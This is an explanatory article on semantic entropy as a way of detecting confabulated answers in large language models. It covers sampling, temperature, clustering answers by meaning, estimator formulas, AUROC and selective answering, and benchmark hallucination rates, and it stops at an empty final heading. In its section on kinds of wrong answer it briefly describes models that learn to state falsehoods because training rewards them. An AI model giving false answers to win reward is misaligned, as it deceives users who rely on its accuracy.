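# Semantic uncertainty in large language models and when checking reliability is worth its cost

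## How a language model answers and why its answers go wrong

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its semantic uncertainty is its uncertainty about what to say, as distinct from how to phrase it. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris" one time and "It's Paris" the next, which is harmless because the meaning is the same. But if it names one target for a little-known drug the first time and a different one the second, something is probably wrong. Researchers usually estimate semantic uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. They hope that large differences indicate an error.

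The warning costs extra because the model has to answer several times instead of once. Whether it is worth the money depends on how models produce answers and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, in view of the question and of whatever it has written so far. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

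*P*(*s* | *x*) = *P*(*s*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *x*) × *P*(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂, *x*) × …

The probability of an exact wording is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each of twenty tokens a probability of 0.9, that wording has a probability of only about 0.12, even though each token was likely.

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, it can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a protein called KRAS when the protein carries a mutation known as G12C. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a different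 mutation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "KRAS G12" the model gives C a probability of 60%, D 30%, and V, a third mutation, 10%. In ten runs one would expect about six right answers and four wrong ones. Only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, differs between runs. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a run that draws D will usually continue into a fluent sentence about G12D.

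A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, higher values make them more even, and lower values favour the most likely token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 to see how much a model's answers vary, and 0.1 to get a single answer to treat as the model's best. They also limited the draw to the fifty most likely tokens.

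### Entropy

Entropy condenses a whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, because its outcome is easier to foresee, and a coin with two heads has zero. More outcomes allow more entropy: four equally likely ones give 1.39 nats and ten give 2.30.

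For the invented Sotorasib probabilities, temperature and entropy move together like this:

| Temperature | G12C | G12D | G12V | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.01 |

The bottom row looks like certainty, but the model has learned nothing new on the way down the table. Had D been the front-runner at 60% and C second, the same model at a temperature of 0.1 would have named the wrong mutation in about 999 runs out of 1,000. A low temperature hides a model's doubt without removing it, which is why anyone who wants to measure the doubt has to sample at a higher one. (Semantic entropy, the most used measure of semantic uncertainty, applies the formula above to groups of answers that share a meaning.)

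### Kinds of wrong answer

People commonly call any fluent but false or unsupported output a hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post accompanying its 2024 paper, the Oxford research group OATML complained that the term now covers almost every kind of error, although there is no reason to expect them all to share one mechanism.

Their own work focuses on one kind, the confabulation, which is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The practical test for arbitrariness is to ask the question again. In the example, "KRAS G12D" is a confabulation, but "KRAS G12C", which the same model gave on another run, is not, because it is true, even though it is just as arbitrary. Repeated asking can therefore show that a question is risky for a model, but it cannot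 by itself show which of the competing answers is right.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish three other mechanisms from this one. First, a model can be consistently wrong because its training data were wrong, as with a common misconception. If nearly every text it learned from had paired Sotorasib with G12D, it would answer G12D on almost every run at any ordinary temperature, and the entropy would be close to zero. Second, a model can "lie", as they put it, in pursuit of a reward. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, so if a false answer scores better than a true one, training can make the false answer habitual. Third, a model can fail systematically at reasoning or generalisation. For example, a model that has learned a faulty rule for converting drug doses will apply it to every dose. OATML added the case of training that does not carry over to a new setting.

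A reader who sees a single answer cannot tell these kinds of error apart. Farquhar and colleagues compared them to illnesses that have similar symptoms but different causes, and argued that each needs its own remedy. Asking the model the same question again helps with confabulation but mostly doesn't help with the other kinds.

These categories can overlap, though. If four in five texts about a fact repeat a misconception, a model may well learn to give the false answer most of the time and the true one occasionally, which combines bad data with arbitrary variation. An arithmetic error can also appear on some runs and not on others. Consistency is probably better treated as a matter of degree. Wrong answers range from those that change with every seed to those that never change, and a check that relies on variation gets weaker as they become more consistent.

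### Scoring a warning

A system with a warning signal can respond to it by cautioning the user, looking the matter up in a database, or declining to answer. The last option is called selective answering. The system answers only when a risk score is below some threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to someone else.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and four wrong, and a check gives each answer a risk score. From the lowest score to the highest:

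| Question | Risk score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right |
| 2 | 0.10 | right |
| 3 | 0.15 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.25 | right |
| 5 | 0.35 | right |
| 6 | 0.50 | right |
| 7 | 0.65 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.80 | right |
| 9 | 0.95 | wrong |
| 10 | 1.10 | wrong |

The usual overall measure of such a check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer to question 3 scored higher than two of the right answers, the one to question 7 scored higher than five, and those to questions 9 and 10 scored higher than all six. That puts 19 pairs in the proper order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A check that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

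The AUROC measures only the ordering. Choosing a threshold and working out how many errors will get through require two more numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and the risk is 40%. With a threshold of 0.6, the system answers the first six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and the risk falls to 17%. Apart from the cost of running the check, the drawback is that the system also withholds its answer to question 8, which was correct.

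Tightening the threshold to 0.2 raises the selective risk back to 33%, because the system then answers only three questions and gets one of them, question 3, wrong. Question 3 behaves like a consistent error, a wrong answer with a low score, so the threshold would have to drop to 0.15 to exclude it.

Farquhar and colleagues reported the same trade-off as "rejection accuracy", the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system rejects the riskiest ones. Here it would be 83% at 60% coverage. They noted that the average of this accuracy over all thresholds is more sensitive than the AUROC to the model's initial accuracy. A mediocre check on an excellent model can therefore leave fewer errors than an excellent check on a poor model.

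### How often leading models guess

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still give wrong answers to questions they could have declined. The most direct recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. On difficult questions, all but three of the models in the first round were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones give developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

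Artificial Analysis' main measure of guessing is the "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half of the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

By that measure, the leading models differ widely. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models don't always score lower. OpenAI's figure fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the test, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September. But three weeks after the October report,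 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A low rate is also not the same thing as knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, manages 8%. The firm also publishes how many questions each model gets right, along with a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, and a little arithmetic turns these figures into coverage and selective risk, if partial answers count as unanswered:

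| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2, the newest Anthropic model on the test, answers more questions correctly than any other model tested. It also gives about six times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, because it so rarely declines to answer. A hospital or law firm should choose between the two based on how much harm a wrong answer would do there compared with no answer.

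These figures show that the problem persists, but not how much of it is confabulation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and the firm asks a model each one once, without search or other tools. Its default temperature is 0.6 for models that reason at length before answering and zero for the others. With one answer per question, readers cannot tell whether a second would have differed. The firm describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but it counts all wrong answers equally, including misconceptions that the model would repeat consistently.

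### Gal's claim

Yarin Gal, a professor of computer science at Oxford and the senior author of the 2024 paper, argued for checking when the paper came out that June. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Gal said that answers from language models are cheap but reliability is the main bottleneck, and that where reliability matters, "computing semantic uncertainty is a small price to pay."

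The release discussed situations where careless errors have serious consequences, such as legal and medical question-answering. It said the method takes several times the computation of a single answer, and called this clearly justified when accuracy is paramount. OATML considers about five sampled answers plenty, but the system must also compare them to see which ones agree in meaning, so the whole procedure takes about ten times the computation of a single answer. The group wrote that this adds pennies per query.

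The value of a check depends on how many wrong answers it would catch, how many right ones it would hold back, and whether something cheaper would do the same job. Gal is plainly right that pennies are little compared with the harm of a wrong drug target in a patient's notes or an invented precedent in a court filing, but a check does not prevent every error. Farquhar warned in the same press release that the method misses consistent mistakes, and a test with one answer per question cannot show how many of the wrong answers of late 2026 are of that kind.

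## Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

The probability of an exact wording does not account for what the words mean. Entropy computed over wordings is therefore high when a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both answers mean the same thing. Measuring uncertainty about meaning requires ignoring differences in wording, which requires deciding when two answers count as the same.

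### Sequence entropy and the length of answers

Sequence entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over exact wordings. For a question *x* it is

*H*(*S* | *x*) = −∑ *P*(*s* | *x*) ln *P*(*s* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every wording *s* that the model could produce. There are far too many to list, so researchers sample some answers and estimate the sum from those.

Length distorts the result, because each further token makes a wording less probable and so raises −ln *P*(*s* | *x*). If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of two tokens has a value of 0.21 nats and an answer of twenty has 2.11. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy, pointed out that long answers therefore tend to contribute more to the entropy. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm by the number of tokens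 *N*:

ln *P̄*(*s* | *x*) = (1/*N*) × [ln *P*(*s*₁ | *x*) + ln *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *x*) + …]

Here *P̄* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For both answers in the example it is 0.9.

Dividing by length assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. That is roughly true for some tasks and false for others. When the right answer is a single name, a model that produces a whole sentence may well be uncertain, and dividing by length removes that evidence. In their tests, dividing by length had a large effect on CoQA, where questions about a supplied passage have both short and longer answers. It had no effect on TriviaQA, where trivia questions mostly have very short answers.

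Length normalisation can also overcorrect. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how several uncertainty scores vary with answer length for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The unnormalised score rose with length, as expected, but the scores that average over tokens fell, making long answers look too safe. For translation, both trends are distortions, because translation quality hardly varied with length. On grade-school maths problems, though, longer solutions really were less accurate. *TokUR* (2025) similarly found that, in mathematical reasoning, normalisation made two scores worse at spotting wrong solutions, and length alone was a competitive warning sign.

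A more basic problem is that *P̄* is no longer the probability that the model produces the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) noted. Three paraphrases with a *P̄* of 0.9 each add up to 2.7, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Farquhar and colleagues still normalised for length, and had to rescale their totals to sum to one. They wrote that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

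### From wordings to meanings

To move from wordings to meanings, Kuhn and colleagues introduced a relation *E*(*s*, *s*′) that holds when two answers mean the same thing. They required it to be an equivalence relation, which imposes three conditions. Every answer means the same as itself. If *s* means the same as *s*′, then *s*′ means the same as *s*. And if *s* matches *s*′ and *s*′ matches *s*″, then *s* matches *s*″, a property called transitivity. Any relation that meets these conditions sorts the answers into classes with no overlaps and nothing left over, and each class *c* is one meaning. The probability of a meaning is then the sum over its wordings:

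*P*(*c* | *x*) = ∑ *P*(*s* | *x*), over all *s* in *c*.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums, *H*(*C* | *x*) = −∑ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*). In practice, a second model checks whether *E* holds by testing for bidirectional entailment, which requires each answer, read with the question, to imply the other. An algorithm then groups the sampled answers into clusters by meaning.

Assigning each answer to exactly one meaning cluster is a simplification. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that an answer might belong to more than one cluster, but assumed, as Kuhn and colleagues had, that each belongs to only one.

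Kuhn and colleagues illustrated the definition with invented answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Answer | Probability of the wording | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 (with the row below) |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | Paris | (counted above) |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The sequence entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.94 nats. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33 nats. If the middle answer had been "Rome", there would have been three meanings with one wording each, and both entropies would have been 0.94 nats. Sequence entropy is therefore the same whether the model gives Paris a probability of 90% or gives Paris 50% and Rome 40%.

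The gap between 0.94 and 0.33 has an exact interpretation. Take any wording *s* with meaning *c*. The model produces it with probability *P*(*c* | *x*) × *P*(*s* | *c*, *x*), where the second factor is the share of *s* among all the ways in which the model would express *c*. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln *P*(*s* | *x*) = −ln *P*(*c* | *x*) − ln *P*(*s* | *c*, *x*).

Averaging both sides over all wordings, each weighted by its probability, gives

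*H*(*S* | *x*) = *H*(*C* | *x*) + ∑ *P*(*c* | *x*) *H*(*S* | *c*, *x*).

Sequence entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of wording within each meaning. In the example, "Paris" makes up 56% of the Paris answers and "It's Paris" makes up 44%, so their wording entropy is 0.69. London has only one wording, so its wording entropy is zero. The Paris answers have a total probability of 0.9, so the average is 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62. Adding the semantic entropy of 0.33 gives the sequence entropy of 0.94, up to rounding.

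This is the chain rule of classical information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states that the joint entropy of two variables is the entropy of one plus the conditional entropy of the other given the first. The rule applies here because, for a given question, the wording determines the meaning. Semantic entropy therefore can never exceed sequence entropy. However, the identity does not hold in general for length-normalised probabilities, because they are not true probabilities.

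A large wording term does not affect the AUROC if it is the same for every question, because adding a constant to every risk score leaves their order unchanged. If the term varies between questions, sequence entropy can misrank them. Suppose a model has five equally likely ways of phrasing one correct answer. Its sequence entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, and its semantic entropy is zero. On another question, it names each of two drug targets 50% of the time, always in the same words, which gives 0.69 on both measures. Sequence entropy ranks the first question as riskier, even though every phrasing gives the correct answer. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) showed that measures based on distances between answers have the same weakness, by splitting the spread of answers into a part within meanings and a part between them.

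### Whether wording ever gives errors away

Adding the wording term to semantic entropy can improve the ranking only if, among questions with similar semantic entropy, the term tends to be higher where the model is wrong. This could happen if a model states well-learned facts in stock phrases but varies its phrasing more on subjects it has learned poorly.

In the best-known comparison, though, differences in wording looked mostly like noise. Across thirty combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy also scored higher than the log-probability of a single answer, at 0.760 versus 0.662 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and 0.702 versus 0.622 on MedicalQA.

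Other results go the opposite way. In one of the experiments in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), length-normalised entropy scored higher than semantic entropy on BioASQ (0.686 to 0.601) but lower on SVAMP, a set of school maths problems (0.722 to 0.751). *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared grouping short answers by exact match, which counts paraphrases as different answers, with grouping them by entailment, the theoretically recommended approach. Grouping by entailment lowered the AUROC of every method that relies on agreement, by 1.1 to 2.6 points, on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches.

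The drop may mean that the differences in wording held some information about errors, or that the entailment model merged pairs with different meanings. *Anchor and Check* audited 200 pairs that the model had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong, but it did not measure how much of the drop these mistakes explain.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the judge's effect more cleanly by replacing only the judge. On TriviaQA, averaged over three small models, the token entropy of a single answer (the average entropy of its successive token choices) scored 0.669, while semantic entropy scored 0.577. Semantic entropy rose to 0.840 when they replaced the entailment model with an encoder they had trained to recognise when two answers give the same fact. Most of token entropy's apparent advantage on TriviaQA therefore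 came from a poor judge. When a judge splits paraphrases into separate clusters, semantic entropy includes some of the uncertainty about wording that it is meant to exclude.

Hoche and colleagues' results on HotpotQA, where answering a question means combining several facts, are harder to dismiss. Token entropy scored 0.738, while semantic entropy rose from 0.674 to only 0.725 with the new judge. When they reweighted token entropy to emphasise the tokens that carry the fact, its score fell to 0.699, which suggests that the remaining tokens had been informative. But two other measures of disagreement reached about 0.76 on the same questions with the new judge.

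Very high temperatures are another exception. Kuhn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, many answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Their method for judging whether two answers had the same meaning was right on only 61% of the pairs they checked, and normalised sequence entropy outperformed semantic entropy.

The wording term sometimes correlates with error, which helps explain why some low-compute scores based on a single answer do well. But its usefulness varies across datasets, so developers would have to test it on their own questions before relying on it.

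### When two answers mean the same thing

Computing semantic entropy requires deciding which answers share a meaning. This is easy for "Paris" and "It's Paris", but Farquhar and colleagues published a harder case. They asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. Two of the three sampled answers in their table give 1 October 1998 and one gives just 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the test for bidirectional entailment put them into separate clusters. Counting those three answers equally gives a semantic entropy of 0.64 nats instead of zero. The method flagged a probable confabulation, while sequence entropy classified the case correctly. The researchers considered the flag a mistake because the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question.

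How much detail an answer needs depends on the question. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, an early paper on automatic answer grading, uses George Washington as an example. A system asked when he died should say 1799, though "the 18th century" is possibly acceptable. A system asked when he lived might need to give a different level of detail. The same is true of places. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both say where the Citrus Bowl, an American football game, took place.

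*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice can matter. Sampled answers about Albert Einstein's date of birth disagree on the day and the month, but all imply 1879. If the samples contain five equally common dates, the entropy is 1.61 nats over full dates and zero over years. By the identity from the France example, the entropy over dates equals the entropy over years plus the average entropy of the date within each year. A user who needs only the year can ignore the second term, just as most users can ignore the wording.

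When sampled answers disagree only about a detail, it is better to return what they agree on than to withhold the whole answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) tested a method that samples several answers and returns the most specific statement they support. With PaLM 2-M, a Google model, the method cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Other methods achieved a similar cut but produced "I don't know" for as many as 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for this one.

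The similarity of two answers' spelling doesn't show whether they mean the same thing either. In the sotorasib example, a wrong answer differs from the right one, "KRAS G12C", by a single letter. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the example of "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough", which differ by more letters but name the same city.

Software has trouble detecting when similar wording differs in meaning and when different wording means the same thing. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers, changed only the key fact, and found that a general-purpose sentence encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity score of 0.91, where 1 means identical. An entailment model made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence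 naming Paris as the French capital. These errors would make a check for confabulation miss real cases if it used the encoder and flag correct answers if it used the entailment model.

Many short answers make a complete claim only when read with the question. "Paris" alone does not imply that Paris is the capital of France, so Kuhn and colleagues gave their judge the question along with each answer. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) noted that "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are different things but the same answer to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" Leaving out the question also makes error detection slightly worse. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without it, the mean AUROC of one measure fell from 0.759 to 0.742, with a drop in all 18 combinations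 of model and dataset.

Long answers can agree in part. Suppose ten sampled biographies of one person agree on nine of their ten claims, but each gives a different year for the person's marriage. No two of them imply each other, so each forms its own cluster, and the semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as for ten biographies with nothing in common.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking a long text into single claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and measuring the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) replaced the yes-or-no judgement of whether two answers mean the same thing with degrees of similarity. Its measure reduces to a version of semantic entropy if all answers within a cluster are equally similar and answers in different clusters are not similar at all. Degrees of similarity handle partial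 agreement better, but they don't sort answers into separate clusters whose probabilities can be summed, so they don't give the probability of a meaning.

### Sameness for a purpose, and broken chains

These cases have no single correct solution, because what counts as the same answer depends on what someone wants to do with it. The year of an event is enough for a quiz, but a lawyer working out a filing deadline needs the day. The model's uncertainty has no precise value until the objective is stated. Herbold and Lemmerich concluded that whoever measures uncertainty must first state that objective, which could be the exact wording, the main facts, the tone, or whether the answer is correct.

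The judgement is still not arbitrary, because when Bulian and colleagues asked people whether one answer could replace another, given the question and its source passage, any two ratings of the same pair had a 92% chance of agreeing. But they deliberately made the relation one-sided, so a replacement had to keep all the relevant information but could add more. This suits grading answers against a reference, but a one-sided relation cannot be used to sort answers into classes.

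To put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster, researchers have loosened the entailment test in several ways. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argued that implication in one direction is enough when one answer merely adds information. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that work with images, still required implication in both directions but instructed its judge to ignore differences in detail.

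Under a looser test, two answers can both match a third without matching each other, so matching is no longer transitive. An invented third answer to the BSkyB example, "3 March 1998", shows the problem. Under the test that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, "1998" matches both full dates, but the full dates contradict each other. If an algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each existing cluster, the result depends on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins its cluster, "3 March 1998" forms its own, and the entropy is 0.64. VISTA's clustering doesn't depend on order because it merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. But if its judge matched "1998" with both full dates, it would treat the two incompatible dates as one meaning.

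Even the strict test can give inconsistent results, because the model applying it makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked their model against 300 hand-labelled cases for each dataset and found it right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a model with 93% accuracy would get about three of them wrong, and one mistake is enough to link *s* to *s*′ and *s*′ to *s*″ but not *s* to *s*″. They acknowledged that their clusters might therefore depend on the order of comparison, but they noticed no problem in practice, since most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut.

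Later checks were somewhat less favourable. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clusters from entailment judges with human groupings and found that they agreed on 80% to 89% of pairs. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) still requires transitivity in its definition and relies on the clustering step to remove the judge's errors. Clustering can correct occasional errors, but it cannot determine whether a year and a full date are the same answer.

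## How semantic entropy is computed

Computing semantic entropy takes three steps: sampling, clustering and calculating the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues set out these steps in 2023, and later work has kept them. But researchers have done the last step in three ways, one of which does not give an entropy. For the same ten answers, the three methods can produce scores of 1.42, 0.80 and 0.59 nats.

### Sampling the answers

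The program asks the model the same question *M* times. *M* is usually ten, because Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty answers and saw no significant improvement after ten. The model also gives one more answer, using a method that favours its most likely wording, and this serves as its actual reply. Researchers grade the reply and check whether the entropy of the other ten answers predicted the grade. The entropy is therefore a score for the question, and it is the same whether the reply agrees with seven of the ten answers or only one.

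Sampling the ten answers at a higher temperature makes them more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference.

They also used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This can exclude a rare meaning from the entropy calculation. In the invented Sotorasib example, C and D already account for 90%, so the program would never sample V. The entropy over the two remaining mutations would be 0.64 nats instead of 0.90.

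### Grouping them by meaning

The second step uses a language model to test for bidirectional entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their program attaches the question to both answers, joins the two texts with a separator, and runs the model once in each order. The answers share a cluster only if the label is "entailment" both times. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They prompted it with the question and both answers to produce one of the same three labels. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

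The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to the first cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. Comparing with one member per cluster is enough as long as sameness of meaning is transitive.

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names G12V. The program makes 11 comparisons if the G12C answers come first and the G12V answer last, and 23 in the least favourable order. It would make nine if all ten answers agreed and 45, one for every pair, if they all differed. Each comparison requires two judgements, one in each direction.

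In practice, a model's sampled answers to a question usually form few clusters. With the largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested, ten answers to a TriviaQA question formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model's reply was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8.

### From clusters to a number

The simplest estimate uses only the sizes of the clusters. Seven, two and one out of ten give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is

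−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues called this version discrete semantic entropy. They introduced it because OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, and found that it performed about as well as their main version. But its scores are coarse. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so many questions get tied scores.

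When the token probabilities are available, an estimate can use them as well. The one in the 2023 paper averages the negative logarithm of the probability over the distinct clusters:

*H* ≈ −(1/*K*) × [ln *P*(*C*₁ | *x*) + … + ln *P*(*C*ₖ | *x*)],

where *K* is the number of clusters. Kuhn and colleagues described this as an unbiased estimator of the entropy, but Aichberger and colleagues pointed out that it isn't. An average of this kind is correct only if each cluster counts as often as the model produces it. Here a cluster counts once whether it holds nine answers or one.

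Suppose there are two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.11 and 2.30. Ten typical samples would contain the first meaning nine times and the second once, and the average over all ten would be 0.33 nats, which is the true entropy. The average over the two clusters is 1.20. The error grows as the model becomes more certain:

| Probabilities of two meanings | True entropy (nats) | 2023 estimate (nats) |
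|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 2.31 |

For the ten Sotorasib answers, with cluster probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives 1.42 nats. This is too high, because the entropy of three meanings can be at most 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. The formula still predicted errors in the original experiments, probably for two reasons. First, it is correct when the meanings are equally likely, so its value tends to rise with the number of clusters, and there were more clusters when the reply was wrong. Second, the worst overestimates are rare, because a meaning with a probability of 1% appears in only about 10% of ten-answer samples.

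The 2024 paper instead adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each cluster and divides each sum by the total for all clusters, so that the results sum to one. It then applies the ordinary entropy formula. Suppose each of the seven G12C answers has a length-normalised probability of 0.9, each of the two G12D answers 0.6, and the G12V answer 0.3. The cluster sums are 6.3, 1.2 and 0.3. Dividing by their total, 7.8, gives 81%, 15% and 4%, and the entropy is 0.59 nats.

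That is lower than the 0.80 from counting because a likely answer now counts twice, by turning up more often among the samples and by having a larger weight each time. This double counting has little effect on real data. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared the two sets of cluster probabilities for five models on four datasets. On average they differed by at most about five percentage points in total, and usually by much less. The weights helped mainly when a very rare meaning turned up in the sample, because they reduced its influence. Someone with access only to a model's text therefore loses little by counting.

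Correcting the 2023 formula mattered more. Aichberger and colleagues tested a corrected estimate on a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta. It raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the AUROC rose from 0.438, which is worse than guessing, to 0.864.

Some of this gain may not come from the correction. They also found that results improved when they rescaled the probabilities outside the logarithm but not those inside it. This adds −ln *Z* to the entropy, where *Z* is the total of the cluster probabilities before rescaling. The extra term is large when the model gave all its sampled answers low probabilities, so it brings back some of the uncertainty about wording.

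### Long passages

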